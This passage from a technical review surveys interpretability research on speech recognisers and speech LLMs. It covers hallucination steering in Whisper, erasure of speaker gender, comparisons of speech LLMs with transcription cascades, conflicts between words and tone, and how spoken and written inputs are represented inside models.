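The English figures are for the easier portion of LibriSpeech, and the Chinese ones are for a multilingual test set called FLEURS. At its lowest hallucination rate, large-v3 makes 75% more errors in English than it does without steering. Steering only layer 32 reduces hallucinations nearly as much and adds far fewer English errors. Accuracy in Chinese drops severely in every case. The researchers attribute this partly to the SAEs, which had no Chinese speech in their training data and distort it even without steering.

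A low hallucination rate alone does not show that steering improved a model. Steering layer 1 of Whisper small reduced the hallucination rate to 0.9% but raised the word error rate to 124%, which can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. The full test set also includes some clips with human voices, so a few of the outputs counted as hallucinations could be correct transcripts.

Steering the encoder reduces hallucinations, but that doesn't prove they begin there. *Calm-Whisper*, an earlier method, switches off a few self-attention heads in the decoder. On a collection of city noises, this reduced large-v3's hallucination rate from 96.0% to 24.1%, while steering encoder layer 32 reduced it to 30.7%. Aparin and colleagues infer that the encoder's activations already reflect the coming hallucination. Their classifier results support this only moderately. Given one clip that caused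 a hallucination and one that didn't, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly about 74% to 80% of the time on the full test set, averaged over layers.

### Speaker traits that recognition may not need

A speech recogniser has to transcribe the same words identically whoever says them, yet its activations contain a lot of information about the speaker. Glazer and colleagues' probe identified the speaker's gender from the activations of Whisper large-v3's encoder with 94.6% accuracy. When they asked Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, for the speaker's gender, it answered correctly 87.8% of the time.

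Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, tested whether recognisers need this information by erasing it, a technique that other researchers have since applied to speech LLMs. Their method makes the average activation for women equal to the average for men while changing the activations as little as possible. After that, no linear probe can do better than guessing. The formula is

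$$f(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with gender, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The researchers applied this after each layer in turn, before passing the activations to the next one.

For the large version of wav2vec 2.0, the word error rate on LibriSpeech barely changed, from 2.76% to 2.77%. For HuBERT it rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, or 40% more errors. Krishnan and colleagues describe the impact as minimal, which fits wav2vec 2.0 better than HuBERT. HuBERT may use gender information, or the erasure may have damaged something else. Erasing an unrelated direction of similar importance would help distinguish these explanations.

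Early layers could also undo the erasure. A linear probe could not detect gender at the start of any layer, but it could detect gender almost fully by the end of the early ones, because the erasure left traces that only a non-linear method could detect. The last two layers could not recover it. The experiment shows that wav2vec 2.0 can produce its transcript without linearly detectable gender information at the end of the network. It doesn't rule out that earlier layers use such information, perhaps to adjust for differences between voices.

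Where gender information is located helps explain why the last layers don't need it. In the final four layers of both recognisers, a probe could find gender only in the first and last frames of a recording, which often contain silence. Fine-tuning for transcription seems to have removed it from the frames that carry the words.

Accent is harder to separate from the words, because it affects how a speaker pronounces each phoneme. How well Whisper represents accent is also less clear. *Beyond Transcription* reports 97.0% probe accuracy for four accents at layer 22 in its main text, but its appendix lists 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Accuracy is unlikely to change that much between nearby layers, so the two sets of figures probably come from different tests.

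Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to study accent in four audio codecs, which compress speech into the discrete codes that many speech LLMs use. They measured how much accuracy an accent classifier lost when it received SAE features instead of the codec's own vectors. They then gave it either the list of active features without their strengths, or the strengths without the list. The strengths were more informative for DAC, a codec designed to preserve sound, while the list was more informative for Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, which learn partly from self-supervised speech models.

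Wang and colleagues treat a small loss of accuracy as a sign that the features are interpretable, but a small loss only shows that the features preserve accent information. A person might still find them meaningless. The researchers also didn't change any features, so it isn't known whether a system built on these codecs would use those features to respond to accent.

In translation, unlike transcription, the speaker's gender can affect the correct output. "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureuse* in French when a woman says it and *je suis heureux* when a man does. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) probed models that translate English speech into French, Italian and Spanish. Traditional encoder-decoder models captured the speaker's gender, while newer ones that connect a speech encoder to a text translation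 system through an adapter did not. The newer models also defaulted to masculine forms more often.

This fits the idea that a translation model needs gender information to choose the right form, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways, including how they were trained to translate. Erasing gender information from an encoder-decoder model and counting how many feminine forms become masculine would test the idea directly. A speaker's voice doesn't always match the gender they identify with, so a model that relies on voice will sometimes confidently choose the wrong form.

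## Comparing speech LLMs with transcription followed by a text model

A cascade translating "I am happy" into French has to guess between *heureux* and *heureuse*, because its language model receives only the transcript. A speech LLM could also use the speaker's voice. To test whether speech LLMs do this, researchers compare their answers with those of cascades, or keep the words the same and vary how they are spoken.

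### How much a recording adds to its transcript

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, uses the term acoustic surplus for the potential advantage of audio:

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

Here $A$ is the recording, $T$ is its transcript and $Y$ is the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

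Suppose someone replies "fine" and is sincere half the time and sarcastic the other half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The transcript reads "fine" in both cases, so it carries 0 bits about the speaker's sincerity. If tone of voice always reveals which is meant, the recording carries 1 bit, a surplus of 1 bit over the transcript. If the tone is misleading one time in ten, the recording carries about 0.53 bits.

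The surplus can't be negative, because a recogniser works only from the recording. The surplus describes what information is available, not whether a model uses it, so a speech LLM can still do worse than a cascade.

The cascade equivalence hypothesis concerns tasks with a surplus near zero, where the audio adds almost no useful information to the transcript, such as naming the topic of a news story. It predicts that a speech LLM will give the same answers as a cascade with the same language model, including the same wrong ones. Billa argues that any model that recovers the transcript "will necessarily produce the same downstream predictions", but two models can answer differently from identical text. The hypothesis therefore has to be tested empirically, with the same language model in both systems.

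### Agreement between speech LLMs and matched cascades

Billa therefore paired Whisper large-v3 with the language model inside each of three open speech LLMs: Llama 3.1 8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio, and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. Google doesn't offer the language model inside Gemini 2.0 Flash separately, so Billa compared Gemini with a "strong" cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B.

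The six tasks and the percentage of correct answers were:

| Task | Strong cascade | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 38.8 | 37.5 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 48.4 |
| News topics (4 options) | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Sentiment (2 options) | 88.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Common-sense questions (5 options) | 79.3 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 80.2 |
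| Emotion in *Friends* (7 options) | 51.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| Sarcasm in TV shows (2 options) | 60.0 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 68.1 |

In the first four tasks, synthetic voices read text aloud, so an accurate transcript contains everything needed to answer. The last two tasks use the actors' own voices.

The table is a poor measure of the effect of audio because none of the three open models contains the strong cascade's language model. Ultravox trails that cascade by almost 9 percentage points on common-sense questions, but the difference between Ultravox and a cascade using its own Llama model was not statistically significant.

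Two systems that each score 85% could also fail on different questions. To compare individual answers, Billa used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two systems give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With four equally common news topics, $p_e$ is 25%. If the systems agree on 95% of stories, kappa is (0.95 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.93.

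Agreement between Ultravox and its matched cascade, measured by kappa, was 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. Two cascades with the same language model but different sizes of Whisper had a kappa between 0.93 and 0.98, so Ultravox is almost interchangeable with a cascade on news topics, but not on the other two tasks. Matching the language model mattered, since kappa on common-sense questions was only 0.65 between Ultravox and the strong cascade.

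When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcript was correct. For example, both systems filed a story about iTunes selling a charity single under business instead of technology. Random choice among the three wrong topics would give 33% agreement, but any two reasonable classifiers might agree more often than that because both might confuse technology with business. Matched pairs also consistently shared more wrong answers than pairs with different language models, which is more informative than the comparison with chance.

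Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched cascade, with a kappa of 0.85 on news topics, 0.54 on sentiment and only 0.05 on sarcasm. Its accuracy on sarcasm was 52.8%, barely above guessing, so the low agreement there doesn't necessarily mean that it uses the voice. Training on audio may also have altered the language model inside Qwen2-Audio, and comparing it with a matched cascade can't rule that out.

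All three open models did worse than the strong cascade on emotion, where the voice should help most. Gemini's 68.1% on sarcasm is the strongest evidence in the table that a model uses the voice, but there is no matched cascade to compare it with, so Gemini could just be better at recognising sarcasm from the words.

### Which system copes better with noise

On clean recordings of the sentiment task, Gemini led the strong cascade by 2.0 percentage points. With several other people talking as loudly as the speaker, Gemini trailed by 5.6 points. At this noise level, the cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the text-based tasks, while the speech LLMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and common-sense questions. Billa attributes the cascade's advantage to Whisper's training data.

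A Korean experiment had the opposite result. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) gave systems a written passage and a spoken question about it. All 1,500 questions used the same synthetic voice. They compared a newer speech LLM, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B. The speech LLM scored higher at every noise level, with 76.1% against 72.3% on clean speech and 55.5% against 45.6% when the noise was 10 decibels louder than the voice.

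Avoiding transcription errors can't explain all of Qwen2.5-Omni's lead, because Qwen2.5-7B scored only 72.9% when given the exact written question, less than Qwen2.5-Omni scored from clean audio. The language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni therefore seems better at this task than the one in the cascade. The lead grew from 3.8 to 9.9 points as noise increased, which is better evidence that direct audio input helped. The two studies used different languages, models and kinds of noise, so neither establishes which design copes better with noise in general.

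### Is there a transcript inside the model?

Billa also looked for an internal transcript in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate layer as if it were the last. In Ultravox, 34% of the words and word pieces decoded at layer 31 appeared in the true transcript. For one recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the decoded text contained fragments in several languages. Some of these matches will be common words such as "the", so a comparison with the transcripts of other recordings would help show how many occur by chance.

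Billa tested whether the words decoded from Ultravox are enough to produce its answers by giving them to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (kappa 0.94). On common-sense questions, kappa was 0.25, and the copy's accuracy was 33.1%, compared with 66.9% for Ultravox. A few key words can identify a topic, but for most questions Ultravox must be using information that the logit lens doesn't recover.

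Billa then tested whether the models need this text, using concept erasure, the technique that Krishnan and colleagues applied to speaker gender. A linear method called LEACE erased information about the words:

1. Save the speech LLM's activations at nine layers for 1,000 utterances.
2. At each layer, find the directions that predict a property, such as which word comes first.
3. Remove them at all nine layers whenever the model runs, including while it writes its answer, so that unaltered layers can't restore the information.
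4. Measure the accuracy again, and repeat with other properties and with random directions.

For Ultravox, the accuracies (%) were:

| Property erased | Directions removed | News | Sentiment | Common sense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| First word | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 34.5 |
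| Character in each frame | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 | 53.2 |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 | 51.2 |

Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary. Accuracy did fall to 0% after the erasure, but this is weak evidence for that conclusion. A model that had lost only the content of the recording could still guess, and would get about half of the sentiment questions right. An accuracy of 0% suggests that the model no longer produced valid answers. The erasure also changed the activations the model used to write its reply, which could explain this failure.

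The random control is also flawed, because it removes the same number of directions, but randomly chosen ones probably carry much less of the activity than those chosen because they predict words. Even so, random erasure lowered Ultravox's score on common-sense questions by 12 points and more than halved its accuracy on emotion. A fairer control would remove directions that carry as much activity but don't predict words.

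The same problem affects Billa's conclusion that the models retain pitch and loudness but hardly use them. Erasing these two properties lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only 3 points but lowered its accuracy on common-sense questions, where pitch is irrelevant, by almost 20. Billa suggests that the erasure may have captured peculiarities of the synthetic voices. In Qwen2-Audio, erasing pitch and loudness cut accuracy on emotion from 43.5% to 25.5%, but random erasure cut it further, to 19.1%.

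The comparison of answers is therefore stronger evidence than the erasure. It still depends on synthetic voices for every text-based task and models that their developers have since replaced.

### When the words and the voice disagree

Suppose a speaker says "Well done—now we're both trapped" in an angry voice, an example from *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026). A system that relies on the first two words will probably label this as happiness. The LISTEN benchmark, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, contains 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. They cover four conditions:

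- neutral words with an emotional voice, such as "It's eleven o'clock" said angrily
- words and voice that express the same emotion
- words and voice that conflict, taken from sarcastic television dialogue
- sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs

When the words were neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion from the recording 34.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 34.0%. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so both models used the voice to some extent. Adding the transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's to 19.8%, even though the recording already contained the words. Qwen2.5-Omni's drop suggests that neutral text can outweigh an emotional voice.

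In the conflict condition, the best accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 39.0% for always choosing the most common emotion. Chen and colleagues found that the models labelled most sarcastic clips as ridicule or frustration, whatever the specific emotion. For laughs and sighs, the best accuracy was 22.7%, below the 32.6% for always choosing the most common label.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely transcribe rather than listen. But even when words and voice agreed, the highest accuracy was only 43.1%, so part of the problem is that these models were bad at classifying emotion from any source.

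Other tests add written text to the prompt that contradicts the recording. Billa's *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) found that models tended to follow the text over the spoken words, even when instructed to follow the audio. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) paired recordings with false written claims about the voice, such as that a female speaker was male. Averaged across models, the answers followed the text in 78% of conflicts.

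Qwen2-Audio followed a false claim in the text about the speaker's gender, even though a probe could identify the gender from the model's encoder with 100% accuracy. When Banerjee and colleagues blocked attention in layers 10 to 21 from passing information directly from the claim to the words of the answer, free-form answers followed the text 38% of the time instead of 100%. Blocking the direct route to a multiple-choice answer changed nothing, apparently because information from the claim had already reached the words of the question and options. Blocking access to a claim is close to deleting it from the prompt, so the drop mainly shows that the model could use the voice when nothing contradicted it.

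Natural speech usually contains milder conflicts between words and voice. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) measures this mismatch in three existing collections of recordings. It rates the words and the voice separately on pleasantness, intensity and dominance, then calculates the distance between the two sets of ratings. For OpenAI's GPT-audio, an increase of one standard deviation in mismatch raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25%.

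Jing and Laban interpret this as the difficulty of combining two sources that disagree. Their data support this interpretation best for scripted emotional sentences. On spontaneous opinion videos, the same mismatch raised the odds of an error by 20% when GPT-audio received the recording and by 22% when it received only the transcript. For these videos, the mismatch score may partly identify utterances whose words are hard to interpret.

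Adding the recording to the transcript raised GPT-audio's accuracy on the scripted sentences from 84.7% to 87.3% with one prompt and from 81.4% to 90.7% with another. On dialogue from *Friends*, it lowered accuracy with both prompts. Emotion in a conversation often depends on what came before, and the models received each line on its own.

### Models that do use the voice

The clearest evidence comes from *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026), which tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open models on 92 tasks. Removing the audio would also remove the words, so to measure the value of the original recording, the study compared it with synthetic voices reading the same transcript, and compared the written transcript with and without the recording. The sound of synthetic speech could affect the first comparison, and how a model combines text with audio could affect the second, so a gain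 that appears in both is more credible.

| Tasks | Model | Accuracy with recording | Gain over synthetic reading (points) | Gain over transcript alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording (e.g. emotion, speaker) | Open models, average | 46.7% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Patterns within it (e.g. stress, intonation) | Open models, average | 33.5% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
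| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 26.4 | 22.6 |

On tasks that depend on the words, both gains were close to zero, as expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly uses more than a transcript. Some of its gain on whole recordings may come from background sounds rather than the voice, because that group includes questions about the scene. This caveat doesn't apply to the stress and intonation tasks.

Earlier models seem to have had particular trouble with emphasis. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) found that leading speech models did poorly on sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. On *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which uses pairs of recordings with identical words, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged speaking style correctly 83.8% of the time but emphasis only 43.5%. A model can therefore use the overall sound of a voice without registering which word the speaker stressed.

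Open models often contain information that they fail to use in their answers. Peng and colleagues joined two utterances by the same speaker and asked which was higher in pitch. A probe on layer 4 of Gemma-4 12B was right 97.9% of the time, while the model's answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe's task was easier, because it was trained on labelled examples and was given the boundary between the utterances.

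Training closed much of this gap. Peng and colleagues added small trainable adapters to the layers of two models where such information became harder to read, and trained them on 219 hours of audio with questions about it. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on stress, intonation and similar patterns rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, and its accuracy on tasks about the words barely changed. But many of the test questions had the same formats as the training questions. On seven tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, whose formats did not appear in training, Qwen2.5-Omni gained 4.3 points and Gemma-4 lost 4.1.

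### Acting on the sound of a call

A model can describe a voice correctly when asked and still ignore it when choosing what to do. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested this with VoxParity, a set of 183 phone-call scenarios in which the words stay the same but the right action depends on the sound. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday, but the agent should put the disconnection on hold if a medical monitor is beeping in the background.

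Mangla ran each system and a cascade on both the exact transcript and the audio, to separate the effect of sound from skill at handling calls. A system's score is its improvement from transcript to audio minus the cascade's improvement. If a speech LLM takes the right action on 35% of calls from the transcript and 50% from the audio, while the cascade goes from 33% to 34%, the speech LLM's score is 15 − 1 = 14 points.

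Of the 23 current systems that could take this test in September 2026, 11 did significantly better than the cascade. Those 11 included only one of the seven commercial systems for live conversation. The four best systems all identified the medical monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold. Mangla estimates that perfect recognition of such sounds would raise these four systems' average score by only 4 points, while perfect use of the sounds they already recognise would raise it by 28.

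When the instructions contained the relevant rule, 18 of the 23 systems did better than the cascade, compared with one when they did not. A system that follows a customer's words when its instructions don't say otherwise may therefore be missing the rule rather than ignoring the voice. Adding the missing rule raised the rate of correct actions by 17 points in both models that Mangla tested this way.

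Describing the caller's voice in the prompt also helped. *Represented but Ignored* similarly found that, on simpler tasks, models did better with a written cue such as "(with sadness)" than with the recording itself. These models can use information about a voice more easily when it is given as text.

Synthetic speech is a more serious limitation for VoxParity than for the news task, because in VoxParity the sound determines the answer. An automatic judge approved 247 of the 309 clips used for scoring without human ratings, and it had agreed with people on only a third of the clips that both assessed. In a separate check, listeners chose the intended cue 78% of the time.

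Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, designed a speech model around the language model's stronger performance on text. Its speech encoder gives the language model a written transcript plus a vector that summarises the voice. They aimed to reduce the modality gap, the loss of accuracy when a question arrives as speech instead of text, and report the smallest gap among leading speech LLMs of similar size. By default, the encoder averages the voice over the whole utterance, which makes it hard to represent which word was stressed. They also describe a version that inserts voice vectors between the words, which might solve this.

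### The gap in generated speech

Text also helps models that produce speech. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) compared three models that started from the same small text model and learned from the same recordings or their transcripts. One generated only text, another generated only speech, and the third generated speech along with an internal text stream that ran slightly ahead of it.

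Each model continued prompts of about three seconds. Whisper transcribed the spoken continuations, and a separate language model, OLMo 3 7B, measured their perplexity, which is low when the words are predictable from what came before:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability of each token given the earlier ones. A perplexity of 50 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

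With training data and prompts from Emilia, a collection of varied online speech, perplexity was 30.2 for the text model, 186.5 for the speech-only model and 53.0 for the model with both. Increasing the speech-only model's training data from 10,000 to 45,000 hours helped much less than adding text, reducing perplexity from about 182 to 149. Llama-Mimi, a speech-only model with 16 times as many parameters and 24 times as much data, only matched the small model with an internal text stream.

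The text stream mostly improved the choice of words. The sequences of phones were about equally realistic with and without it. The speech-only model kept closer to the prompt's voice (a similarity score of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for the model with text) and had slightly better predicted sound quality. Measures of emotion favoured the model with text, but Chou and colleagues caution that these measures may reflect the words as well as the voice.

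Perplexity is an imperfect measure of coherence because bland or repetitive text is also predictable. Whisper's transcription errors could also raise the perplexity of spoken output. The combined model's internal text had a perplexity of 45.1 and its transcribed speech 53.0, so these errors can't explain much of the speech-only model's result unless its speech was far harder to recognise. Unlike the speech-only model, the combined model also received a transcript of each prompt, but it kept a large advantage when both generated speech without a prompt.

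## Tracing spoken and written input inside the same model

Speech LLMs often answer spoken questions less accurately than written ones. Cui and colleagues tried to reduce this modality gap. Because the words and the language model are the same in both cases, researchers can compare the two versions layer by layer and look for where they diverge. Similar activations at some layer suggest that the model represents speech and text similarly there, but it may still process them differently in later layers.

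### The same question in two forms

Most of these comparisons follow the same steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers depend only on the words, and record them, usually with a synthetic voice.
2. Run the written and spoken versions through the model and save the activations at every layer.
3. Match the speech vectors to the text tokens. A three-second question has about 10 text tokens, but Qwen2-Audio's language model receives about 75 vectors for it.
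4. Compare the activations at each layer, the answer that each layer favours, and the final answers.

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to four open speech LLMs. The study used SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of an exam-style multiple-choice test, and four two-option reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The table shows accuracy on 300 questions from each, and the gap in the study's main evaluation, which used different prompts and scoring.

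| Model | Test | Written | Spoken | Gap (points) | Gap in main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SpeechMMLU | 72.3% | 66.7% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| | BBH | 69.7% | 62.0% | 7.7 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | SpeechMMLU | 57.3% | 50.0% | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| | BBH | 50.0% | 56.7% | −6.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | SpeechMMLU | 55.3% | 33.3% | 22.0 | 43.1 |
| | BBH | 42.3% | 49.0% | −6.7 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | SpeechMMLU | 67.0% | 16.3% | 50.7 | about 58.8 |
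| | BBH | 57.3% | 29.3% | 28.0 | about 12.1 |

On BBH, the gap for MiniCPM-o and Qwen2-Audio reverses between the two evaluations. The scoring program couldn't find an answer in 98 of MiniCPM-o's 300 replies to written questions and 81 of Qwen2-Audio's, and counted these as wrong. A gap of a few points may therefore reflect how a model formats its replies.

One BBH task, "web of lies", accounts for most of Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy gap between written and spoken input. It describes a chain of people, each of whom says whether the previous one lies, and asks whether the last one tells the truth. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the question was written and 52.0% when it was spoken, where guessing would give 50%. There was no gap on the navigation task.

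*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in a Qwen model and a Phi-4 model. When the web of lies task was excluded, the Qwen model scored 1.9 points higher with speech than with text, and the Phi-4 model's gap between the two shrank from 13.1 points to 3.9. Having the models list the people before answering raised spoken accuracy on this task by 16.4 points for the Qwen model and 24.4 for the Phi-4 model. With written questions, the same instruction raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 8.8 points but lowered the Phi-4 model's by 4.4.

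Qwen2.5-Omni can apparently solve web of lies problems from an imperfect transcript but not from the audio, which suggests that misheard names don't fully explain its failure on speech. Hsu and colleagues gave it Whisper's transcripts as written questions. Whisper's word error rate was 9.7% on web of lies and about 3% on the other tasks. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy across the four tasks was 71.5% with these transcripts, compared with 61.5% for direct speech and 74.1% for the exact text. If its accuracy on web of lies had been near chance with the transcripts, its overall accuracy would have been about 9 points lower than with the exact text, instead of 2.6.

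### Before speech reaches the language model

Speech and text models trained separately organise words differently. In *From Words to Waves* (2025), Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues compared HuBERT with BERT, a text model, and with two models trained on both speech and text. They sorted each layer's word vectors into 600 clusters and checked whether at least 90% of the words in a cluster shared a known category, such as a part of speech. Clusters that matched linguistic categories appeared from the first layers onward in BERT. In the speech models, they appeared in the middle layers and were most common in the upper ones.

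One BERT cluster contained nationalities and ethnic groups, while one HuBERT cluster contained names beginning with the *j* sound. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that speech models devote less capacity to linguistic categories. The test can't quite establish this, because a cluster organised by sound fails the 90% criterion even if a probe could recover the grammatical category from the same vectors.

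Ersoy and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. HuBERT was right on 93.3% of positive reviews and BERT on 95.0%. On negative reviews, the figures were 87.5% and 93.2%. The researchers suggest that negative feeling in speech depends more on intonation, which is harder to learn. But a speech synthesiser had read these written reviews aloud, so the sentiment was in the words. HuBERT may instead have had more trouble with negation and other combinations of words.

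Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, examined the vectors that the connector, or adapter, passes to the language model in three speech LLMs: SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. They used 1,000 recordings in each of 12 languages. For each vector, they found the nearest token in the language model's vocabulary. They then classified each spoken word by the first of these descriptions that fitted:

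- **Transcription:** one of its tokens matches the word.
- **Translation:** a token matches the word's translation.
- **Related meaning:** a token has a similar meaning.
- **Transliteration:** the tokens contain more than half of the word's sounds in the right order.

For the French sentence *il est mort à Osaka mardi* ("he died in Osaka on Tuesday"), the tokens near *mort* spelled its translation, "died". The token near *mardi* was "Sunday", which is the wrong day but counts as related in meaning.

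Over 90% of the nearest tokens in SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal were English, whatever the language of the recording. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio often translated, even from languages outside their own speech training. Phi-4-Multimodal mostly transliterated, for example representing the French *mari* ("husband") with pieces such as "aris" and "ari". Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest the speech encoder causes this difference. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, which was trained to transcribe speech and translate it into English, while Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder was trained only to transcribe. This is plausible, but the three systems also have different adapters and language models.

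The method gave interpretable results for at most half the words, depending on the model and language. A half-second word has about twelve vectors in Qwen2-Audio, six in Phi-4-Multimodal and one or two in SALMONN, so Qwen2-Audio has many more chances to match a word. This could partly explain why it appeared to transcribe more often than SALMONN. Applying the same test to tokens from a different word would show how many matches occur by chance.

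### Latent text in interleaved models

Some models learn from sentences that switch between text and speech. A training example might contain "the monkey climbed" as text, the next few words as codes for sounds, and "tree" as text again. The model is trained only to predict what comes next, not to transcribe. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) found in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* that such models still develop something like a transcript in their intermediate layers.

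Researchers applied the logit lens to interleaved models based on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. In the main Llama model, speech codes dominated the predictions up to layer 2. Text tokens then dominated until about layer 25, and speech codes returned in the last layers. For the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" appeared among the text predictions, although it was not in the prompt.

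To measure this, they synthesised 282 short prompts, each with one correct completion. The logit lens placed the current spoken word among its ten most likely tokens in 62% of cases, the next word in 24% and the answer in 42%. A linear probe recovered the current word 88% of the time. Results were similar for 2,100 natural recordings from seven collections, where the logit lens recovered the current word in 72% of cases.

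A word counted as recovered if it appeared at any layer and at any speech position within the word, so there were many opportunities for a chance match. To check for this, Sternberg and colleagues scored other, equally common words the same way, and these appeared much less often. But the recovered words usually appeared at only a few positions. The comparison between text and speech predictions also used the position where each was strongest, so it doesn't show that the rest of the word's vectors become text-like.

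The combination of training data and starting point mattered a great deal:

| Starting point | Training data | Current word recovered | Answer recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | 1/3 interleaved, plus separate speech and text | 48.8% | 26.4% |
| Text model | 2/3 interleaved, plus separate speech and text | 49.1% | 24.0% |
| Text model | 5/6 interleaved, plus separate speech and text | 2.7% | 4.0% |
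| Text model | Separate speech and text only | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Random weights | Separate speech and text only | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The effect almost disappears when interleaved data makes up five-sixths of the training data, so interleaved data can't be the whole explanation. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that such a mix contains too little pure speech and text.

Models with more recoverable words also tended to score higher on a test of factual knowledge from speech, which checked, for example, whether a model gave a higher probability to "the colour of a banana is yellow" than to the same sentence with "red". The rank correlation was 0.70, and the reported p-value implies 14 models. Since these models differed in size, starting point and training data, better training could have improved both scores independently. Increasing the latent text in one model and retesting its knowledge would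 test the link more directly.

The latent text also contains errors. In the logit lens output, "Pakistan" first appeared as "pack" and "white" as "why", and both became correct as more of each word arrived. "Lime" also appeared as "line". A model that reasons from such text could make the same mistakes as a cascade, although the experiments don't show that these models use the text.

### Similar activations, different answers

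Hsu and colleagues compared spoken and written questions with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is related to representational similarity analysis:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle \bar{K}, \bar{L}\rangle}{\lVert \bar{K}\rVert\,\lVert \bar{L}\rVert}, \qquad K = XX^{\top}, \quad L = YY^{\top}$$

$Y$ has one row for each text token in the question, and $X$ has the matching speech vectors. $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of positions in the spoken version, and $L$ does the same for the written version. The bars mean the averages have been subtracted. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Because it compares patterns, the score can be high even if the spoken and written vectors point in different directions.

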